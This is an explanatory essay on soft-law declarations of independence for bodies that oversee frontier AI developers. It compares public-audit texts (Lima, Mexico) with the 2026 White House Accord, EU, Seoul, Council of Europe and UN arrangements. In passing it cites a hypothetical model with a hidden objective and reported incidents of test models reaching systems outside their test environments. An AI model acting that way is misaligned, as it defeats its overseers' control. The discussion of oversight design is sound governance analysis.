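# Non-binding declarations of independence for bodies that oversee AI developers

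## What an independence declaration says and whom it addresses

An independence declaration is a short text in which auditors, governments or companies state that a body overseeing a powerful organisation must be free from outside influence, run its own affairs and have access to what it examines. It creates no legal duty, so lawyers class it as soft law. The best-known declarations concern supreme audit institutions, the public offices that examine how a country's government spends its money, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office. Governments and companies have recently begun to use similar language about oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

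Some of the people who check on a frontier developer test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others examine whether the company's safeguards work, or whether its staff follow its published safety rules. All of them depend to some degree on the company's cooperation, because it holds the models and records and employs the people who understand them. An independence declaration is meant to keep that dependence from determining their findings.

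### Four kinds of oversight body

Public institutes and regulators need to be independent of AI developers, but independence from the government they belong to may be harder to achieve. A writer for Policy Gradients, a policy publication, gives an American example in which someone builds a model with a hidden objective that favours a particular organisation. Agencies such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have every reason to look for such an objective if it favours an AI company, but none if it favours the executive branch, which houses every American institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models.

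Outside evaluators and auditors are private firms, non-profits or university groups. They depend on the developer for access to the model and sometimes for income. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests) to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some had received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. Many outside assessors are small and so vulnerable to financial dependence, as a contributor to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a developer creates a conflict of interest by picking its own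 safety auditor.

Removing the developer's money does not quite solve this, because somebody else then has to pay. The same mapping found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds much of the visible field. An evaluator with only two or three possible patrons has a reason to care what they think. (The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true pattern could be better or worse.)

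Board committees and trusts are part of the developer's own legal structure. They have the easiest access to the company's records, but they are also the closest to its managers, who prepare most of what these bodies read. They need to be independent of management and of the commercial interest it serves. This kind of body and the outside auditor are the two that appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text that six AI companies signed in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

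Pressure on international expert panels comes mainly from the states that nominate the members and pay the costs. Public auditors faced a similar problem when they considered who should audit international organisations. Their answer was to draw the members mainly from national audit institutions, whose staff were people whose independence others had already tried to secure.

### The Lima and Mexico Declarations

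Those auditors have an association, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). It began with 34 institutions at a congress in Cuba in 1953 and now has 195 full members, according to Du's *Dedication to XXV INCOSAI*. In October 1977 its ninth congress, in Lima, adopted the Lima Declaration, whose 25 sections open *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration*, INTOSAI's booklet of its two main texts on independence.

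The Lima text's central claim is that auditors will not do their job objectively or well if they answer to the audited organisation or if outsiders can pressure them. It therefore calls for the constitution to establish the audit institution, set the procedure for removing its members, and guarantee a supreme court's protection against interference. The institution should be able to apply for money directly to whoever decides the national budget, and to spend its allotment as it sees fit. It should also have access to all records of financial management, with deadlines for handing them over. The text acknowledges that a state auditor can never be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state, and calls only for as much independence as the work requires.

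Thirty years later the association's congress in Mexico City turned the idea into eight principles. INTOSAI, in *Documents*, calls the two declarations together the "Magna Carta of external government audit". The current edition of the later text is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), where SAI stands for supreme audit institution. In substance the principles are these:

1. The country needs a constitution or statute that lays down in detail how independent the auditor is, and this legal framework has to operate in fact.
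2. The heads of the institution need security. The process for appointing, reappointing and removing them must be independent of the executive. Their terms must be fixed, and long enough for them to work without fear of retaliation. No one may prosecute them for the normal discharge of their duties.
3. The auditors need a broad mandate and full discretion in using it. The mandate covers the use of public money, the collection of revenue, the legality of accounts, the quality of financial management and the efficiency of government operations. Neither the legislature nor the executive may direct which issues the auditors choose or how they plan, conduct and report an audit. Government policy itself stays out of bounds unless legislation requires otherwise; auditors examine how officials carry it out. The auditors have duties too. They stay out of the management of the bodies they audit, keep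 their staff from growing too close to them, and work to recognised audit standards and a code of ethics.
4. Auditors need timely, direct and free access to all the documents and information necessary for their statutory work.
5. They have a right to report their results, and should also have a legal duty to do so at least once a year.
6. They decide what goes into a report and when it appears, subject to any requirements in legislation, and they may publish it once they have formally delivered it to the proper authority.
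7. Somebody has to follow up. The auditors send their reports to the legislature or to the audited body's governing board for review, and keep their own system for checking whether the audited body has acted.
8. The institution needs adequate staff, equipment and money, and manages its own budget. The executive should not control these resources. If they fall short, the auditors may appeal directly to the legislature.

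Most of the declaration sets out what lawmakers should enact and what ministers should not interfere with. Only a few provisions, chiefly in Principles 3 and 7, concern conduct that auditors control themselves. Yet auditors wrote the text, and an association of auditors cannot legislate. INTOSAI says only that its founding principles may inform governments and parliaments and serve as a reference when a country sets up its auditor's mandate.

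The 2007 preamble acknowledges that "no SAI currently meets all of these application provisions", meaning the detailed conditions under each principle. It calls those conditions an ideal and leaves other good practices for achieving independence to separate guidelines. INTOSAI kept the acknowledgement when it amended the preamble in 2018.

The UN General Assembly has supported the declarations without making them binding. It encouraged states to apply both texts in resolutions of 2011 and 2014, and again in the 2024 resolution *Promoting and fostering the efficiency, accountability, effectiveness and transparency of public administration*. The Assembly recognised, in almost the words of the Lima text, that auditors cannot work objectively without independence, but it asked states to apply the principles "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures". A government that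 keeps its auditor under the finance ministry can cite that clause in its defence. INTOSAI's members evidently regard the matter as unfinished. In the *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025), they backed a new global project on the independence of audit institutions and endorsed a revised framework for measuring how those institutions perform.

This model depends heavily on parliament, which supplies the money, receives the reports and presses for follow-up, and is separate from both the auditor and the ministry under audit. A public institute that oversees AI developers may have a similar backer. A non-profit evaluator or a board committee has none, so it would have no one to appeal to under Principle 8.

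Secrecy is another difficulty. The Lima Declaration extends public audit to companies only where the government holds a substantial stake or exercises a dominating influence, and it requires reports on those companies to respect industrial and trade secrets. Much of what an overseer would want to publish about a frontier developer is a trade secret of some kind, so an overseer could comply fully with the declaration and still tell the public rather little.

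### Independence, autonomy and access

The eight principles mix three conditions that people often confuse. Independence means that no one with a stake in the result can influence it. Autonomy means that the body controls its own hiring, spending, choice of subjects and timing of publication. Access means that it can see what it has to examine. A ministry's internal audit unit has access to the files but largely lacks independence and autonomy, since it is subordinate to the head of the department it audits. A university group that tests an AI model only through the public website has independence and autonomy, since nobody at the company can tell it what to write, but it has no more access than any customer.

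Principle 2 is mainly about independence, Principle 4 about access, and Principles 3, 6 and 8 about autonomy. Principles 5 and 7 fit none of these categories. They concern what happens to the findings, which is easy to overlook in debates about access.

Each condition can also be met on paper but not in practice, a difference lawyers describe as *de jure* versus *de facto* independence. For example, a statute may guarantee an auditor's budget, but the finance ministry may pay it late every year. The conditions can also conflict. An evaluator who spends months inside a developer learns far more than one who visits for a day, but also makes friends there. Principle 3 warns auditors about this kind of closeness.

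### What an audit standard adds

A body that is free from outside pressure, governs itself and can open any file must still decide which files to open, how many are enough and what it may conclude from them. An operational audit standard sets rules for these decisions that are precise enough for a third party to check whether an audit met them.

Public auditors have a large collection of standards, the International Standards of Supreme Audit Institutions (ISSAIs). INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) heads the collection and defines an audit as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to see whether actual conditions match established criteria. The table compares the two declarations with that document and the accompanying standards on ethics and quality.

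| Matter | In the two declarations | In the audit standards |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A broad mandate, within which the auditor chooses the issues | A common formal understanding, before work starts, of subject, objectives, access to data and the report to come |
| Evidence | Access to all necessary documents | Enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person, and evidence that is relevant, valid and reliable |
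| Method | Sampling on a given model; manuals for staff | A risk assessment, then a choice among procedures such as inspection, inquiry, recalculation and reperformance |
| Conflicts of interest | No part in management; no close relationships | A code of ethics, with procedures to check that staff comply |
| Reporting | At least one report a year, with content for the auditor to decide | Findings tied to evidence, and standardised wording where the auditor gives an opinion |
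| Quality review | An instruction to use recognised standards | A system for finding and correcting weaknesses in the auditor's own work |

Auditors must document their work fully enough for an experienced colleague who knew nothing of the audit to understand what they did, what they found and why they reached their conclusion. They must also be open about how much confidence they offer. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor states positively that the subject complies with the criteria in all material respects. With "limited assurance", the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. An evaluator who spends two days with an AI model and finds no dangerous ability can offer at best something like limited assurance, and without a shared vocabulary a reader may well mistake it for reasonable assurance.

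The rule on missing evidence is perhaps the most useful here. If auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, and the gap is both material and pervasive, they disclaim an opinion. A refusal of access then shows up in the published result. Under a declaration alone, the same refusal breaches a principle, but outsiders may never hear about it.

Quality review is similar, except that it examines the auditor. INTOSAI's *Quality Management for SAIs* requires an audit institution to do seven things: establish a quality system, set objectives, assess the risks to them, respond to those risks, monitor the system and fix its defects, evaluate whether it works, and document the whole process.

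The Lima and Mexico Declarations are supported by other INTOSAI pronouncements, arranged in a single framework of principles (which include both declarations), standards, and guidance on applying them. Principle 3 of the Mexico text directs auditors to recognised standards, and the *Fundamental Principles* build on Lima and refer auditors to Mexico for the meaning of independence. Separate principles for financial, performance and compliance audits sit below the *Fundamental Principles*, followed by detailed standards numbered from 2000 to 4899, with many gaps. The financial series includes the accounting profession's International Standards on Auditing. An institution that adopts the ISSAIs and cites them in a report has to comply with every one that is relevant to the audit. INTOSAI's *What does a reference to the ISSAIs mean?* explains that the citation also implies that the institution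 meets the requirements on ethics and quality.

Auditors still have to use judgement, but the standards narrow the room for it and require them to record how they used it. For instance, a matter is "material" if knowing about it would probably influence the decisions of the report's users, and the auditor has to judge who those users are and what they need.

For AI developers, the lower tiers are the open question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an audit requires both the access that a declaration promises and something to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the White House Accord specifies no single testing method.

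### Obligation, precision and delegation

Calling declarations soft and audit standards hard combines several distinctions. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which is about international agreements, proposes that a rule can be hard in three ways. Obligation means that the rule legally binds the parties. Precision means that it defines unambiguously what they must, may or must not do. Delegation means that the parties have given someone else the authority to interpret and apply it, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules.

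Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary independently. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that damage the ozone layer, is binding and very detailed, but states delegated little authority to carry it out. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is fairly precise but expressly not binding. In American antitrust law, the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" is vague, but it works because courts can decide what it covers and have built up precedents. Abbott and colleagues regard combining vague rules with strong delegation as a common and effective response to uncertainty.

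Where no court or other third party has authority, however, an imprecise rule is usually interpreted by the people it was meant to restrain. But making a rule more precise doesn't always make it more effective. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

On these scales the Mexico Declaration is low on obligation, since its drafters had no power to make law and the General Assembly only encourages states to follow it. Its precision is uneven. It is easy to check whether an auditor reports "at least once a year", but very hard to prove that a term of office is not "sufficiently long" or that a document was not "necessary". The text delegates almost nothing at the international level, because it gives no court or panel the power to rule on whether a country complies. The Lima Declaration does ask for protection by a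 country's own supreme court, which would add delegation in any country that enacted it.

INTOSAI's audit standards are more precise than the declarations. Audit institutions choose whether to adopt them, and the standards do not override national law, so they too impose little obligation, at least until an institution adopts them or a legislature requires them. Abbott and colleagues classify technical standards in general the same way, as having high precision and little obligation or delegation.

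Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, emphasise that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements and that these have significant advantages. A soft text can also lead to a binding one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and had weak institutions behind it, but states later wrote many of its ideas into a binding covenant that set them out in more detail and created modest bodies to implement them.

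For AI oversight, the scheme's practical value is in diagnosing whether a failed declaration lacked obligation, precision or delegation. A developer might endorse a declaration promising its outside evaluator all necessary access, then withhold the records of a safety incident. Perhaps nothing obliged the company to keep its word, in which case a statute or an enforceable contract would have helped. Perhaps it had a duty, but the word "necessary" let it decide that the evaluator could manage without those records, in which case the evaluator needed a standard that listed them. Or perhaps the duty was binding and the records were listed, but only the company could rule on whether it had complied. These failures look the same from outside, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

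## What has been promised about independent oversight of AI developers

In some recent texts on the oversight of AI developers, developers promise to let somebody examine them. In the others, evaluators, governments or vendors set out what would make an examiner independent, as public auditors did at Lima and Mexico City. Until somebody has settled what counts as independent, a developer can keep a promise to hire an independent auditor by hiring a compliant one. Even an evaluator with an excellent code of independence has nothing to evaluate if no developer gives it access.

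### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, among those who came to the White House that day but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon both train their own large models.

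The commitments fit on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording, which describes four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors the capabilities of its models, and their alignment (whether they behave as intended), during training and deployment. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
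2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people who run the controls and the people who audit them. It receives reports from both and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

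The line about hacking was prompted by recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine recounts. The structure is much older than those incidents. Banks, manufacturers and listed companies have long combined management controls with internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. This is meant to keep managers from being the only judges of whether their own controls work.

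None of these promises is enforceable. The Accord creates no penalties or certification scheme and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote House Speaker Mike Johnson calling it "a statement of principles" and Trump calling it "morally binding". Trump also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", but the four layers give no company a role in checking another. The closest provision is a promise to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices.

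The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The third layer matters most for outside oversight, but the drafters left more unspecified there than in any other layer. The word "independent" appears three times in the third and fourth layers and is never defined. Mondaq notes that the passage does not specify the auditor's qualifications, the standard of independence, the testing method, the form of the report or any duty to publish it. The government does not select or approve auditors, so presumably each company will choose and pay its own. The passage does not promise access either. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for anyone to come in and get into these models because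 they are so complex. If anything, that complexity is a reason to settle in writing what an outsider may see.

Two smaller choices of wording could matter as much. One is "auditor or evaluator". An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluator typically tests the model, and a company could pick whichever it finds less intrusive. The other is "operating as intended", because the intention is the company's. An auditor might find that weak controls work exactly as designed, and the Accord would give that auditor no clear mandate to say that the design is poor.

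The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The committee has no obligation to act in a particular way on a serious finding, or to tell anyone outside the company about it. Under the Mexico Declaration, by contrast, auditors have a right to publish, and a legislature or governing board outside their control follows up. When a developer says it has passed an independent audit, readers may have to rely on the developer's own account of what the auditor examined.

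Mondaq calls these gaps understandable in a short voluntary text, which seems fair. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the Accord was "a start". The December meeting was the first chance to fill some of the gaps.

### The December milestones

The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump had announced on 4 October. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the group. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part in xAI's place.

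Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do. By 31 December 2026 it will:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 it will:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance with the Accord.

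These dates make the Accord usefully more precise, because on 1 January anyone can ask a signatory whether it has an auditor and who that is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the milestones don't specify how an auditor qualifies or what an audit consists of. Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but, as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

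The order of events is also odd, because each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. An early start may help the auditor plan, but it could also draw the auditor into advising on the standards and then auditing the company against them. Public auditors try to avoid this sort of entanglement with management. If the board committee meets on time, it will probably have no audit report to read.

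The White House statement, as quoted by CNA (2026), is also looser than the Accord in places. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. They will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which omits the word "independent" and describes a different task from assessing whether controls work. This may only be shorthand, since the Accord still stands. But neither text has an agreed definition behind it, so a company could cite whichever wording suits it.

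### Earlier pledges in Seoul and Brussels

Five of the six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had already made a pledge of this type. They were among sixteen developers that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework explaining at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and what the company would do then.

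These commitments give outsiders a small role. When companies assess risk, they should consider, "as appropriate", the results of external evaluations by groups such as independent evaluators or their home governments. They should also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks and in checking that the company follows its framework. A developer could therefore keep this last commitment by truthfully publishing that no outsider took part.

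The Accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny, because its signatories promise to bring in an outsider. But they need not publish anything, whereas the Seoul companies agreed to publish their frameworks and to be open about how they carry them out, with exceptions for sensitive information.

In the European Union, a voluntary code supplements a binding law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, models capable enough to do harm on a large scale) to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have their models tested by qualified, independent external evaluators as well as by their own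 staff. They may omit external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code describes what evaluators need in more detail than the Accord or the Seoul text, but it uses terms that are open to interpretation, such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The developer makes the first judgement about how much access is enough. An evaluator who disagrees can cite the Code, but it contains no list that would settle the disagreement.

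Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but that signing it does not discharge the duty to comply. Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write and the EU then publishes officially, would create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. The Code therefore binds only the companies that sign it. Schwab and colleagues add that even the EU regime does not require third-party involvement.

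The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can supervise models on the market and impose fines under the AI Act. If a company interprets "adequate" too much in its own favour, the Office may disagree. This is the pledge's main strength, because none of the other pledges delegates as much to an outside authority.

### Texts about the overseers themselves

The most binding commitment to overseers' independence is in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Article 26 requires each state that joins the treaty to have one or more effective mechanisms for overseeing compliance, and to ensure that they work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

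On the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, Article 26 is close to the reverse of INTOSAI's audit standards, which are precise but voluntary. The duty is legally binding, but each state decides what is effective and what resources its overseer needs. States report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations. The convention also lets a state choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or address their conduct by other measures, so a country might comply fully with Article 26 without ever inspecting a frontier developer.

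The United Nations named its AI panel the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly appoints its forty members from a shortlist by the Secretary-General, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel synthesises research and does not inspect companies. When its preliminary report came out in July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel's independence was largely asserted rather than established. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into independence from industry and independence from states, and finds that neither the report nor the panel's organising documents address either.

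The report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders. It does not give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from in-kind support. It also does not include declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of such declarations. They also note that governments approve the best-known summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and say it is unclear whether governments filter the AI panel's work in a similar way, or whether the panel even sets its own agenda. The panel's secretariat is within a UN office that has its own policy aims.

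Another criticism is that the panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but then based its claims about what AI can do largely on evidence from developers or people close to them. This criticism applies to other overseers too, because a body with independent members may still depend on the companies for all its information.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. The report was also only a first, preliminary one. They disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They propose fairly ordinary remedies: itemised declarations of interest, a standing conflict-of-interest committee that can make members withdraw from a topic, pooled funding so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

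The fullest statement of what independence would require at a frontier developer comes from outside government. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the Accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several company leaders had just called for embedding outside evaluators in their firms, and the signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions for doing so credibly:

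1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. At a minimum, the developer does not own or govern the evaluator and has no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms of the work. They can speak directly to the board. The company may redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
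4. The company does not retaliate against an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off money.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own senior risk staff, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The fifth condition is cleverly drafted because it defines access as equivalent to a senior employee's, and the company already knows what its own risk staff can open. A list of records would soon be out of date, and the two sides would argue over what "necessary access" meant. The second condition has no counterpart in the Mexico Declaration, which assumes one auditor per country.

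The letter does not specify how much business is "significant", how long a redaction may last or who decides whether a method was reasonable. It allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result, so the evaluator could still depend on the developer financially. To address this, the fourth condition calls for funding that would continue after bad news, but it does not identify a source. The signatories acknowledge that the list is incomplete and want others to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions. They cite the AEF-1 standard as one attempt.

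Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they were partly describing terms they would like for themselves. The same was true of the auditors at Lima, and it does not make the conditions wrong. However, like those auditors, the signatories cannot grant most of what they ask for. Evaluators can refuse contingent fees and publish their methods, but access, protection from lawsuits and permission to publish depend on the developer. The Accord the companies signed eleven days later includes none of those three.

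Vendors have begun to write principles too. In May 2026 AIQA, which sells ratings of how well businesses govern their use of AI, issued the Chicago Principles for Independent AI Assurance. According to its press release, *Six Principles Define What Makes AI Governance Assurance Worthy of Public Trust* (2026), assurance should be independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable. The explanation of "auditable" is rather good: a provider should document its method and evidence so that a qualified third party can reproduce the conclusion. But the principles concern business users of AI more than frontier developers, and they contain nothing on how an examiner gets access. They also call for providers to be free of "commercial or governance entanglement" with those they evaluate. The press release mentions AIQA's first commercial client but does not explain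 how a rating firm could follow that principle while taking fees from a company it rates.

### The texts side by side

| Text or body | Addressed to | Binding? | Independence and money | Access | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (2026) | Six AI companies | No | "Independent" auditor and board committee, undefined; silent on who pays | No promise | The company's own board committee |
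| Seoul commitments (2024) | AI developers that signed | No | Outside evaluators "as appropriate"; silent on who pays | Fuller information for governments and other trusted parties, as appropriate | Nobody in particular |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Developers of general-purpose models | Only on signatories, as a way to show compliance with a binding law | Qualified, independent external evaluators, with exceptions; no fund to pay them | Adequate for the task | The EU's AI Office |
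| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States | Yes, on states that join | Independent and impartial oversight, with the resources it needs | Necessary powers, not listed | A conference of the member states |
| UN scientific panel | Its members and the states that appoint them | No duties for developers | Members serve personally; four named funders, amounts undisclosed | Works from existing research | No conflict-of-interest committee, according to Tucker and colleagues |
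| AI Evaluator Forum letter (2026) | Frontier developers | No | No ownership, other significant business or contingent fees; funding that survives bad news | Equivalent to senior risk staff | Nobody yet; calls for enforcement |
| Chicago Principles (2026) | Firms that sell AI assurance | No | No commercial or governance entanglement | Nothing | Unspecified independent oversight of the provider's method |

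Only the letter is specific about access, and it has no authority. The texts that have some authority are vague, so a developer could meet every commitment in the Accord and satisfy few or none of the letter's conditions.

### How often official texts ask for a third party

Such pledges might matter less if governments already required outside evaluation, but mostly they do not. The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty jurisdictions that write rules for general-purpose AI but host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The team read laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to the end of July 2026 and coded each relevant provision separately.

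Researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ninety provide for self-assessment. Thirty, fewer than a quarter of the total, allow assessment by an independent third party, and some of these are also among the ninety because they offer a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Most provisions that name a kind of test do not define what counts as passing.

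These figures count provisions without weighting them by importance, so governments that publish a lot of guidance have a large effect on the totals. Australia accounts for 25 of the 136 provisions, and 13 of those come from the state of New South Wales. The survey also leaves out the United States and China, where almost all frontier developers are based, so it is evidence of what governments elsewhere think worth writing down.

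Governments that do provide for outside review have usually borrowed the idea from another field. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, as it might for any supplier. Dubai's financial centre accredits certifiers of AI systems under data-protection rules. Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. In these schemes, outside reviewers tend to become involved at certification, after the developer has made most of the decisions that determine how dangerous a model is.

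Governments have been more willing to build their own evaluation bodies. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have one, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most active, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

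## The case for broad principles

Most texts on AI oversight are vague, and defenders of short, general texts think much of that vagueness is useful. They argue that broad wording lets very different parties agree, still applies when methods change, gives a threatened overseer something to cite, and can lead to firmer rules later. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from outside AI.

### Agreement between different legal systems

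The subcommittee behind the Mexico Declaration had a Canadian chair and members from Austria, Antigua and Barbuda, Cameroon, Egypt, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Tonga and Uruguay, according to INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico*. Some countries have an auditor general, while others have a court or a board, so no single procedure for appointing and removing auditors would suit them all. The members could still agree that any procedure must be independent of the executive.

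In some countries, auditors check spending before it happens, which can prevent damage but creates a lot of work and blurs who is responsible. The Lima Declaration leaves each country to decide whether its audit institution should do this, and insists only that every institution examine spending afterwards.

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reports defenders' claims that soft texts are easier to negotiate, accommodate diversity better, and let states promise more than they would if the promise were enforceable. Soft texts are also open to parties that cannot sign treaties, which matters in AI, where the parties include listed companies, public institutes and small non-profits. A detailed rule on board committees would have to settle questions such as whether xAI's committee belongs at xAI or at its owner, SpaceX.

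Parties that agree on broad principles may have agreed only on words. Shaffer and Pollack criticise writers on soft law for focusing on the gains from cooperation and neglecting conflict over who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. A general text lets the parties leave that conflict unsettled. Six companies could agree to an "independent" auditor partly because the White House Accord does not settle who chooses or pays the auditor.

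But an agreement on ends can still set minimum requirements. A country whose auditors only approve spending in advance does not meet the Lima text's requirements, whatever its legal tradition. The Accord has no comparable minimum, such as a ban on owning one's auditor. Differences in legal form are a good reason to leave procedures open, but not a reason to omit a minimum.

### Methods that change quickly

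*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the regulation of frontier AI should be. A rule prescribes conduct. It might require developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it. A principle sets an aim, such as that models be "safe and secure", and developers work out how to meet it. To write a good rule, regulators have to know in advance what good conduct looks like.

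That training technique illustrates the danger. Much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on it, but by 2024 research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required the older technique could have tied companies to the weaker method.

From the 1990s, the American nuclear regulator also moved from detailed requirements towards principles. The requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, yet many considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, whereas in AI the companies know more. This strengthens the case for letting companies choose their methods, but also makes it harder for a regulator to tell whether they have chosen well.

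The right level of detail depends on the requirement. After reviewing nine safety practices, Schuett and colleagues conclude that regulators could already specify what information developers must report about their models. They would keep requirements on preventing misuse and auditing training data fairly abstract for now.

Their recommendation is conditional on governments making the principles mandatory and supervising developers closely. Regulators would need information from developers and powers to investigate and correct bad practice, and some might even work permanently in developers' offices. Independent third parties would test models and check whether companies had followed their own safety policies. Governments should also build up expertise urgently and move towards more specific rules as good practice emerges.

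The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for it, and that developers can tolerate the legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules.

A voluntary declaration such as the White House Accord does not meet the condition. Applying the argument to an independence declaration is also circular, because Schuett and colleagues rely on capable overseers to make vague duties work. The declaration is a vague text about the overseers themselves, and there may be nobody above them to settle what the text leaves unclear.

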